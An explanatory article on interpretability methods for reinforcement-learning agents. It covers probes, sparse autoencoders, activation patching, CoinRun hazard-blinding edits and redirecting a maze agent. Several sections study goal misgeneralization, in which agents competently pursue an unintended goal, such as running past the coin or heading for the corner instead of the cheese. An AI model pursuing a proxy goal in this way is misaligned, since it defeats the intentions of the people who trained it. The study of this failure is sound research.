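# Steering reinforcement-learning agents by editing features in their networks

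## Policy networks, learned directions and the ways to edit them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In most current work the agent is a neural network, and it learns how to choose actions from its observations through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. The result is a large set of numbers that are hard for a person to interpret.

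Steering an agent means changing its behaviour by editing its network's internal activity, or the weights that produce it, without further training. Some researchers have tried to find the numbers inside the network that represent things like the position of a goal or a planned move, and to change them while the agent runs. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They could often send a maze-solving agent to a new place by overwriting a single internal number.

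### The training loop and its two outputs

At each time step the agent receives an observation, for instance the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which in many games is zero most of the time. One run from the starting position to the goal or the time limit is an episode. Training aims for the largest expected return, the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards usually counting a little less:

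return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number just below 1.

A policy network maps an observation to probabilities over actions, or directly to an action. A value network estimates the expected return from a state. This estimate serves mainly as a baseline during training. If an action turns out better than the estimate, the update makes that action more probable. Methods that combine the two are called "actor-critic" methods, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic.

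A single network can output both a policy and a value estimate. In the game agents trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the two outputs share a stack of convolutional layers. In the box-pushing agent trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a layer of 256 units feeds both. An edit to a shared layer can therefore change both the value estimate and the action probabilities, but after training only the action probabilities are used to choose the agent's actions.

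Much of the interest in looking inside these agents comes from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran to the end of the level without regard to the coin. This differs from a loss of capability, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random. It also differs from a badly specified reward, where the agent scores well on a flawed reward, because the CoinRun agent scored poorly on a correct one. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy, such as "go right", that coincides with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions do not guarantee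 that it will occur. Formally, a low-scoring policy misgeneralizes its goal if the agent's path is more probable for something that optimises a reward than for a fixed rule from observations to actions. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, against 0.07 for a path that showed a loss of capability. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

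The policy and value outputs can also misgeneralize in different ways. In one CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. So a feature that raises the value estimate may be a poor predictor of what the policy will do, even when the two outputs share most of their layers.

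### Activations, channels and directions

An activation is a number computed inside the network for one particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every observation. In a convolutional layer they come in grids, and each grid is a channel, whose positions correspond to places in the image or on the game board. Here is an invented 4 × 4 world, with an agent (A), a key (K) and walls (#), beside one channel of a network that observes it:

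```
   board              one channel
 .  .  K  .       0.1  0.0  2.9  0.1
 .  #  #  .       0.0  0.2  0.3  0.0
 .  .  #  .       0.1  0.0  0.1  0.0
 A  .  .  .       0.2  0.1  0.0  0.1
```

The channel's one large value is at the key's position. If the key moves to the bottom right and the large value moves with it, the channel tracks the key. Real layers are bigger. The one that Mini and colleagues edited has 128 channels of 16 × 16 positions, or 32,768 activations.

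A feature is a property of the situation, or of the agent's intended behaviour, that the network represents internally. A feature does not necessarily have its own channel. The usual explanation is superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several coordinates. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which features vary. A single channel is the simplest kind of direction.

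Suppose two channels have the values 2 and 1 at the key's square, so that the activation vector there is h = (2, 1). Suppose also that "there is a key here" lies along d = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product measures how much of the feature is present:

h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

That number is the component of h along d. Neither channel alone gives it.

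### Four ways to find a direction

The most basic method is to plot each channel's activations for several inputs that differ in one respect, such as the key's position, and pick out the channels whose pattern changes with that difference. This requires no training, but it finds only features that line up with channels and that the researcher thought to look for.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a chosen property from activations. For each possible answer k, such as "the agent will leave this square upwards", it learns a vector wₖ and computes a score, or logit:

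lₖ = wₖ · h

Many versions of the probe add a constant to each logit. The answer with the highest logit is the probe's prediction, and wₖ is a candidate direction for answer k. Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes of this form on a Sokoban agent with 32 channels in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With five possible answers and 32 weights for each, such a probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

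A difference vector needs only matched inputs. The researcher runs the network on an input that has the property and on one that lacks it but is otherwise the same, and subtracts:

v = h(with key) − h(without key)

The result contains everything that differs between the two runs, so the more closely they match, the fewer unrelated differences it includes. Averaging over many pairs can help because accidental differences tend to cancel out.

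The remaining method starts without a list of properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of non-negative numbers, one for each learned direction:

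f(h) = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each direction uᵢ has length one and comes with a learned scale sᵢ, so its strength on this input is zᵢ = sᵢ fᵢ(h). The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢ uᵢ

Training adjusts the weights W_enc, the two constant vectors b_enc and b_dec, the directions and the scales to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

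where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. A larger λ gives a sparser description and usually a less accurate one. For one layer of the robot policy OpenVLA, with 4,096 coordinates, Ahmed and colleagues learned 16,384 directions. On one set of tasks about fifty were active at a time, and together they left 19.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The directions come without names. A person or a fixed rule has to attach those afterwards, by checking what is going on when each direction is active.

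### The basic edits

An edit replaces the activation vector h with h′ partway through the network's computation, and the later layers run as usual on h′. The network computes new activations for each observation, so a lasting change normally requires repeating the edit at every step.

Adding a vector uses a coefficient α to set the strength and the sign:

h′ = h + αv

In the example, adding 3d to h gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the component along d from 2.0 to 5.0. If v is a probe's vector wₖ, the addition raises the logit for answer k. Bush and colleagues made this edit. Taufeeque and colleagues preferred the smallest change that brings the logit to a chosen level.

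Removing a component subtracts exactly as much of d as is there:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

With the same numbers, this gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The edit removed only one feature, but it changed both channels and reversed the sign of one.

Clamping sets the component to a fixed value c, whatever it was before:

h′ = h + (c − h · d)d

The vector (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6) after clamping to 4. With an SAE, the usual counterpart is to set one strength zᵢ to c and leave everything else unchanged, including the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct: h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)uᵢ.

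Activation patching, or resampling, takes its new values from another run of the same network. For a chosen set S of channels or positions,

h′ on S = h(other input) on S

and h′ equals h everywhere else. If the other run has the key in a different corner, and the agent now heads for that corner, then the patched activations carried the key's location to the layers that choose the action.

Ablation means removing a feature by setting it to zero or to a neutral value, and zero is not always neutral. In a physical-robot experiment with π0.5, another robot policy, Ahmed and colleagues found that all the activation vectors shared a constant offset that made up 88 to 95% of their length. In such a network, zero may be a very unusual value for a component, and clamping the component to its average would be a milder way to remove the feature's information.

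Any of these edits can produce an off-distribution activation, which is a value or combination of values that the network does not produce in normal operation. If the component along d never goes above 3 in ordinary play, the 5.0 in the example is off-distribution, and the later layers received nothing like it in training. Patching is safer in this respect because each patched value occurred in some run, though it may never have occurred with the activations around it.

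### Readable, predictive or used

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that a feature can be read from it, that it predicts later behaviour, and that the agent uses it.

An accurate probe on new inputs shows that a feature is readable. This is a low bar. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows a phrase from neuroscience for the problem, "decoding from the retina": a good enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. Where each layer depends only on the one before it, anything that a probe can decode late in the network is also present earlier, right back to the pixels. One remedy is to train a second probe on the raw observation and see how much worse it does. Another is the control task, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes in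 a review of the method. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising them, and reports

selectivity = performance on real labels − performance on random labels

Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly. Even a selective probe can mislead if two features coincide in the training inputs. If the key always lies next to a door, for example, a "key" probe may be detecting the door. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises this difficulty and adds that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing, since a different probe might have found it.

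Showing that a feature is predictive requires labels based on what the agent does afterwards. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of a Sokoban board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never", which they could determine only after the episode ended. Probes on the agent's internal state predicted these labels far better than probes on the observation, so the state contained information about the agent's future actions that was not easy to read off the board. Prediction is enough for some purposes, such as warning of a bad move without identifying its cause. But the computation that leads to an action may also leave a trace that no later layer uses, and that trace would predict the action without influencing it.

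Probing cannot show whether the agent uses a feature. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says the difference between information a network contains and information it causally uses is well established, and Belinkov treats probing's inability to tell them apart as one of its main limitations. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

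To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to edit the feature and check that the agent's behaviour changes as the feature's supposed meaning predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model can extract it from the network's state and modifying that state changes the agent's later actions to match. In their experiments, a probe for which box the agent would move next reached an F1 score of 74 out of 100 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms), but edits along its direction had the intended effect on the agent's action in only 5.5% of cases.

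Amplifying a feature that predicts an action can make that action less likely. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature of π0.5 that was active when the arm was about to move in one direction along an axis. Clamping it to a high value cut the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, the opposite of the effect its name suggested. Further probing would not have revealed this.

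Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones. The network may not use the direction, the edit may have been too weak, or copies of the same information elsewhere in the network may have overridden the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that such copies caused some of their failures, because they edited one square while the activations for other squares still encoded the old plan.

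### Control edits

A large enough edit in almost any direction will change what a network does by damaging the computation. The standard control is to repeat the experiment with an edit of equal size in a random direction. In the worked example, the edit 3d has length 3. A control could use the unit vector r = (0.8, −0.6) and add 3r instead, giving (4.4, −0.8). This moves the activations the same distance but leaves their component along d at 2.0. With only two channels, r was chosen to be perpendicular to d. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, a random direction will be almost perpendicular to d anyway. For 4,096 coordinates, the typical cosine between them is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The causal effect of an edit is the change in behaviour compared with no edit or, more strictly, with the control.

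Control edits sometimes succeed too. In one Sokoban test, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. Editing the last layer with trained probe vectors succeeded in 98.8% of cases, while random vectors of similar length succeeded in 27.8% on average. Success rates varied widely across the five random vectors, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so testing only one could have been misleading.

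Random directions may also be too weak a control, since the later layers may hardly respond to them. A stricter control uses directions that the network itself produces. Ahmed and colleagues made both comparisons on OpenVLA. For twelve of fourteen movements, clamping the feature named for the movement raised the share of steps with that movement from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Neither a random direction of equal length nor other active features clamped to the same multiple of their own maximum raised the share by more than 0.08.

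## Blinding a CoinRun agent to chosen hazards

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made one of the earliest edits to a game-playing network in *Understanding RL Vision*. They found directions that represented particular hazards in the game CoinRun, and changed the weights so that later layers no longer received them. The agent then ran into those hazards far more often but kept most of its other skills.

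### The game and the network

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The agent has to dodge stationary buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits, and it finishes a level by collecting the coin at the end. A program generates each level at random, so memorising a few routes does not help.

The network receives one 64 × 64 colour image per step and has no memory, so the game draws the agent's speed in the top-left corner as two grey squares. Five convolutional layers and two dense layers lead to a score for each of nine actions and a value estimate. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed around 1 level in 200.

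Hilton and colleagues worked on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features at the other layers.

### From attributions to features

Attribution divides an output of the network among the activations that led to it. The value estimate can be written as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the layer's activations for observation x and F is the rest of the network. A simple method multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which is the rate at which the output changes as that activation rises. This fails when the output no longer changes with the activation. For example, if an activation adds 0.1 to the value per unit up to 2 and nothing beyond that, the gradient at 4 is zero. The method then gives the activation no credit, although it has added 0.2.

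Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example the average gradient is 0.05, and 0.05 × 4 gives the correct 0.2. Across the whole layer the attributions add up to V(x) − F(0). A positive attribution at some position means that the activation there raised the estimated chance of success. The same calculation works for the score of an action, so it can also trace a choice of action to objects on the screen, but the article concentrates on the value estimate.

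To group the channels into features, the researchers sampled a few thousand observations and put the attributions in a matrix M, with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction in the space of 32 channels, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They factorised attributions rather than activations because attributions give more weight to channels that affect the value estimate than to channels that are merely active.

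Using four directions gave a buzzsaw feature, a coin feature, a feature for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or an enemy moving right. The names are based on the image patches that activated each direction most strongly, but they don't cover everything a feature responds to. For example, the coin feature also responded to one of the grey squares in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed.

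Most of these directions were close to "one-hot", with nearly all their weight on one channel. Taufeeque and colleagues later found something similar in their Sokoban network, where single channels predicted actions better than SAE features did, by an average F1 margin of 5.9%. It seems that elaborate methods for finding directions in small convolutional networks may be little better than inspecting the channels directly.

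The features helped explain some individual failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown curve in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. These examples were hand-picked, and the researchers used an edit as a quantitative check.

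### The weight edit

Let v be the direction for the feature to remove. Multiplying an activation vector by the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

subtracts its component along v, as in the basic removal edit. Hilton and colleagues built this step into the weights. The next convolutional layer looks at a 5 × 5 window, and for each position in the window it has a matrix K of weights from the 32 incoming channels to its 32 outgoing ones. The edit replaces every K with PK, so the layer ignores whatever part of its input lies along v. With three channels and v = (0, 1, 0), for instance, PK is just K with its middle row set to zero. Because the real directions were nearly one-hot, the edit came close to disconnecting a single channel. Changing the weights makes the removal permanent.

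Hilton and colleagues tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

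Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left other failures roughly unchanged, whereas general damage to the network would have raised those too. The edit for enemies moving left was less selective, because deaths from enemies moving right also rose eightfold, from 12 levels to 97. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, which would explain at least some of the rise, since an enemy that the agent fails to avoid while it is moving left may turn around before the collision.

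Making buzzsaws invisible raised the original agent's failures on them to 32.20% of levels, as the last row of the table shows. The edit produced only about 39% of that increase, so the blindness was incomplete. Repeating the procedure brought this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorisation had not picked out.

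The researchers chose the directions by their effect on the value output, but they measured collisions, which depend on the action scores. The policy, which shares the edited layer, therefore relied on these hazard features too. The experiment does not confirm the sizes or signs of the attributions. Both edits concerned hazards, so they also leave open whether the policy used the coin feature.

Hilton and colleagues asked whether editing could improve a network, not just degrade it. Researchers moved on in 2023 to edits that change where an agent goes, starting with the maze agent.

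### Do readable features need varied levels?

The layer with the readable features detects objects, whose positions CoinRun randomises. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the layers before and after that one were hard to read. This led the researchers to the diversity hypothesis: at a given level of abstraction, interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are diverse enough at that level. If a network can succeed by memorising details, training does not push it to learn general features. The researchers mean the "if" half only as a tendency, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

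To test it, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then rated eight features in every network without being told the number. Averaging their published figures for four of the seven gives:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
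| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the ratings are unreliable. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The article calls the hypothesis "highly unproven", and one of its experiments counts against a simple version of it. Randomising the look of the game's characters did not improve a different technique, which searches for the image that most activates a channel and had produced only clouds of colour.

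Later evidence is thin. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained SAEs on 24 networks that played a single Atari game, Ms. Pacman, and judged many of the features interpretable. This is at most weak evidence against the "only if" half, because the training included random repeats of actions to prevent memorisation, DuPlessie judged interpretability by manually inspecting several features, and the study didn't compare the results with those from a more varied game. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on numbers of levels with a stricter rating procedure.

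### Attribution and changes to the game

Attribution had already drawn criticism in reinforcement learning. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers, all based on such maps. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

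They instead proposed counterfactual testing, which means changing the state of the game and checking whether the explanation still holds. Blurring a patch of pixels is a poor substitute because it can produce an image that the game could never show. They used versions of two Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects or alter the score directly.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The strength of this highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, weakening when the bricks moved left and growing when they moved right. A popular reading of the maps is that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels, but if so, the highlighting should have simply moved with the bricks.

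The other game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but barely affected the highlighting on the score. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would do harm. A third hypothesis, based on watching the maps, was that enemies near the player are more salient, but the researchers found no such pattern when they measured the distances.

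*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five ways of making the maps on four Atari games. It checks whether each map depends on the network's learned weights and whether degrading the highlighted input affects the output. Such tests can show that a map is faithful to the network, but not that a person's interpretation of it, such as the one about tunnels, is correct. The unfinished draft *Saliency as causality* instead suggests simulating CoinRun inside a neural network so that gradients can trace an action back through earlier events in the game.

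The CoinRun edits address part of this criticism because they tested a claim about buzzsaws by intervening. The attributions are less reliable where objects always occur together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. On ordinary levels the two networks would give nearly the same estimates, yet one would seem to treat walls as bad. Their estimates would differ much only if someone moved the coin.

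### When the coin may not be there to edit

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents generally ran past it. To find out what the value estimate depended on, the researchers compared 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the maps alone could not rule out that the coin had some effect.

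The network that Hilton and colleagues published has a coin feature, but it also ran past moved coins unless it hit them by accident. Those test levels came from a slightly different version of the game without the grey speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. Even so, the coin feature clearly did not mean the agent was pursuing the coin.

Such an agent may hardly represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent with this problem hand control to an expert trained with coins in random places. They trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, one using the raw image and the other using activations from the first agent's second-to-last layer.

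The controller given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It seemed to respond to ledges, which works fairly well without detecting coins because many coins lay on ledges. An anomaly detector that used the same activations showed no tendency to ask for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representations do not capture the coin.

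This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers did not train a probe for the coin or edit anything, and a controller that learns by trial and error may settle on ledges even if a weak coin signal is available. The second-to-last layer has also probably lost information irrelevant to the action, so an earlier layer could still represent the coin. The results of Langosco and colleagues hint slightly at this, since their agents missed the coin less often than a policy with no information about the coin would have. However, Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found that networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward did not adequately represent the relevant features, even though their error on ordinary test data was low.

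The answer may also differ from one training run to the next. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed. This seems to be mainly because some had learned to detect the goal through the image's red channel and others through its green channel. A direction found in one agent may therefore have no counterpart in another with the same training and the same score.

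If the coin is missing from a layer, no edit to an existing direction there can make the agent seek it. Adding a fixed vector might make the agent jump more or stop running right, but the change would not depend on where the coin is. It would be more promising to work on an earlier layer. A researcher could train a probe there on levels with moved coins, check that it finds the coin away from the end wall, and then change the weights so that this signal feeds into a feature the policy already responds to, such as one for a place to land. None of these studies tried that. If no layer has a usable signal, a separate detector would have to supply the coin's location, with its output written into the activations at every step.

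The remaining option, which may be the easiest, is more training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often.

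## Redirecting a maze agent that looks for cheese

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin may hardly have represented it. But when Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent with a similar fault, they found that several channels about halfway through its network marked the position of a piece of cheese, even in a maze where the agent went elsewhere. By changing those channels, they could often, though not always, send the agent to a place they chose.

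### A mouse with two destinations

The agent came from Langosco and colleagues, who trained fifteen networks of the same design on randomly generated mazes. The player is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese ends the episode with a reward of 10. When training network n, they always placed the cheese somewhere in the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on network 5, which was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

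The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives the whole maze as a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses between four moves and standing still. It has no memory. The mazes fit on a 25 × 25 grid, with padding around the smaller ones. They have no loops, so only one shortest route connects any two squares.

When the cheese lies outside the training region, the agent sometimes collects it and sometimes walks on towards the top-right corner. In some mazes it does neither and settles in a dead end. The informative mazes are those with a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part. Here is an invented example:

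```
 .  .  .  .  T
 .  #  #  #  #
 D  .  .  C  .
 .  #  #  #  #
 A  .  .  .  .
```

The mouse (A) reaches the decision square (D) whether it is heading for the cheese (C) or the corner (T). From there, the cheese is three steps to the right, and the corner is six steps away through the upper corridor. If the cheese were in the upper corridor instead, the mouse would reach it either way, and we couldn't tell from its route which of the two it was heading for.

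### Predicting the choice

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes. They dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, and tested it on mazes held out from the fitting. It used three measurements:

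- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner (about 2.2 squares in the example)
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese (3)
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese (also 3, since no wall forces a detour)

The three distances together predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes, with a little over a third fewer errors than the baseline. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of the distances grew. Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

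The third measurement, straight-line distance, matters more for explaining the agent's behavior than for predicting it. An agent trying only to reach its reward quickly should respond to the number of steps, because the walls determine how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still improved the predictions when the regression included the number of steps, and concluded that being visually close to the cheese makes the agent pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The two distances had a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the researchers were more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance. They repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, with about 550 mazes each. The weights on the other two measurements had the expected sign every time, but the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three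 networks and had the wrong sign in a fourth.

Going to the corner instead of to the cheese is only part of what the agent learned. In the discussion of their original post about the project, Mini and colleagues point out that reaching the top-right region would not have been enough to earn the reward in training, since the mouse still had to find the cheese there. The exception is network 1, which was trained with the cheese always in the corner square and never goes out of its way for cheese. Network 5 had to detect the cheese to do well, at least within a small region, which is probably why it has cheese-related features to edit.

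### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers searched mostly by eye for activations that tracked the cheese. They built a maze editor that redrew the activations whenever they moved the cheese, and looked through the 128 channels of one layer about halfway through the network. In channel 55, values were positive at the cheese's position and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese slightly but reliably, with no other visible effect.

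They found eleven such channels by inspection. Not all agents have dedicated channels like these. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent with several targets that uses shared channels, in which the size of the activations indicates the target.

A channel whose activations follow the cheese might also carry other information, or the agent might not use any of the information it carries. Mini and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the channels matter only because they give the cheese's position, patching in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect, however different the walls are.

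Across 200 mazes, patching the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice largely through the cheese's position, but not entirely, since patching would otherwise have had almost no effect when the position stayed the same. The 40% counts any change of action, so it is not a success rate for redirection. Even perfect redirection would change the action in fewer than 100% of cases, because the new cheese position may lie in the same direction as the old one, or in a part of the maze where the agent would ignore real cheese too.

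A second version of the test included a control. The researchers patched either the cheese channels or eleven others picked at random, and averaged the change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Patching random channels had about the same effect wherever the cheese was in the second maze, so information about the cheese is not spread throughout the layer. For the cheese channels, the position of the cheese made a small difference in the expected direction. But patching them from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed the agent's behavior more than patching random channels did, which is awkward. Mini and colleagues thought these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicted.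 They suggest that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on actions, and that the average can hide large changes at a few important squares. The second suggestion seems right, because most squares lie in corridors where the agent has no reason to change its action.

### Overwriting one activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false peak in the channel should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's activations to +5.5 at every step and did not edit the layer's other 32,767 activations. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze. The channel's 16 × 16 positions cover 25 × 25 squares, so each position corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide, and the edit marks an approximate location rather than an exact square.

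The mouse often walked to the marked place and ignored the real cheese, even though the real cheese was still in the image and the other ten channels still marked it. The researchers also tried replacing the rest of channel 55 with a constant negative value, which removed the real cheese's peak from that channel. The mouse went to the marked place about as readily as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. The channel's effect seems to come mainly from where its positive values are.

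The edit easily steered the mouse to places in the upper right, but when the target was far from the usual route to the corner, the mouse often went to the corner instead. Patching in activations from another maze showed the same pattern. If the cheese in that maze was near the corner, the mouse went to the cheese's location, but if the cheese was far away, the mouse usually ignored that location and headed for the corner. The researchers guessed that an edit of about eleven activations would work in the largest mazes 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right, but they had not measured either rate.

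Among the eleven channels, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. The later layers evidently use these copies of the cheese's position in different ways.

### A score for redirection

To measure the effect over whole mazes, Mini and colleagues defined the normalized path probability. Take the shortest route from the start to a target, with n steps, and let pᵢ be the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step i. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

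score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose that a target is four steps away and the correct moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The joint probability of making all four is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.324

and the score is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75. The mouse would follow this route without a mistake about one time in three, not three times in four.

Taking the root makes near and distant targets comparable, since a constant probability per step gives the same score at any distance. But the gap between the score and the joint probability widens quickly as the path gets longer. With a probability of 0.75 at every step, the joint probability of walking the whole path without a mistake is 0.32 for four steps and about 0.00001 for forty. These figures understate the mouse's chance of reaching the target, because they leave out walks in which it pauses, or takes a wrong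 turn and comes back, and still arrives.

The researchers removed the real cheese to reduce variance, then computed the score with each open square as the target. Removing the cheese also removed a competing destination, so this test was easier than the demonstrations with cheese in the maze. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one activation in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing one activation in each of the eleven channels, at a strength of +1.0, raised the average to 0.695. Spreading the edit over more channels worked better than strengthening the edit to channel 55, as one would expect if the later layers combine several copies of the position.

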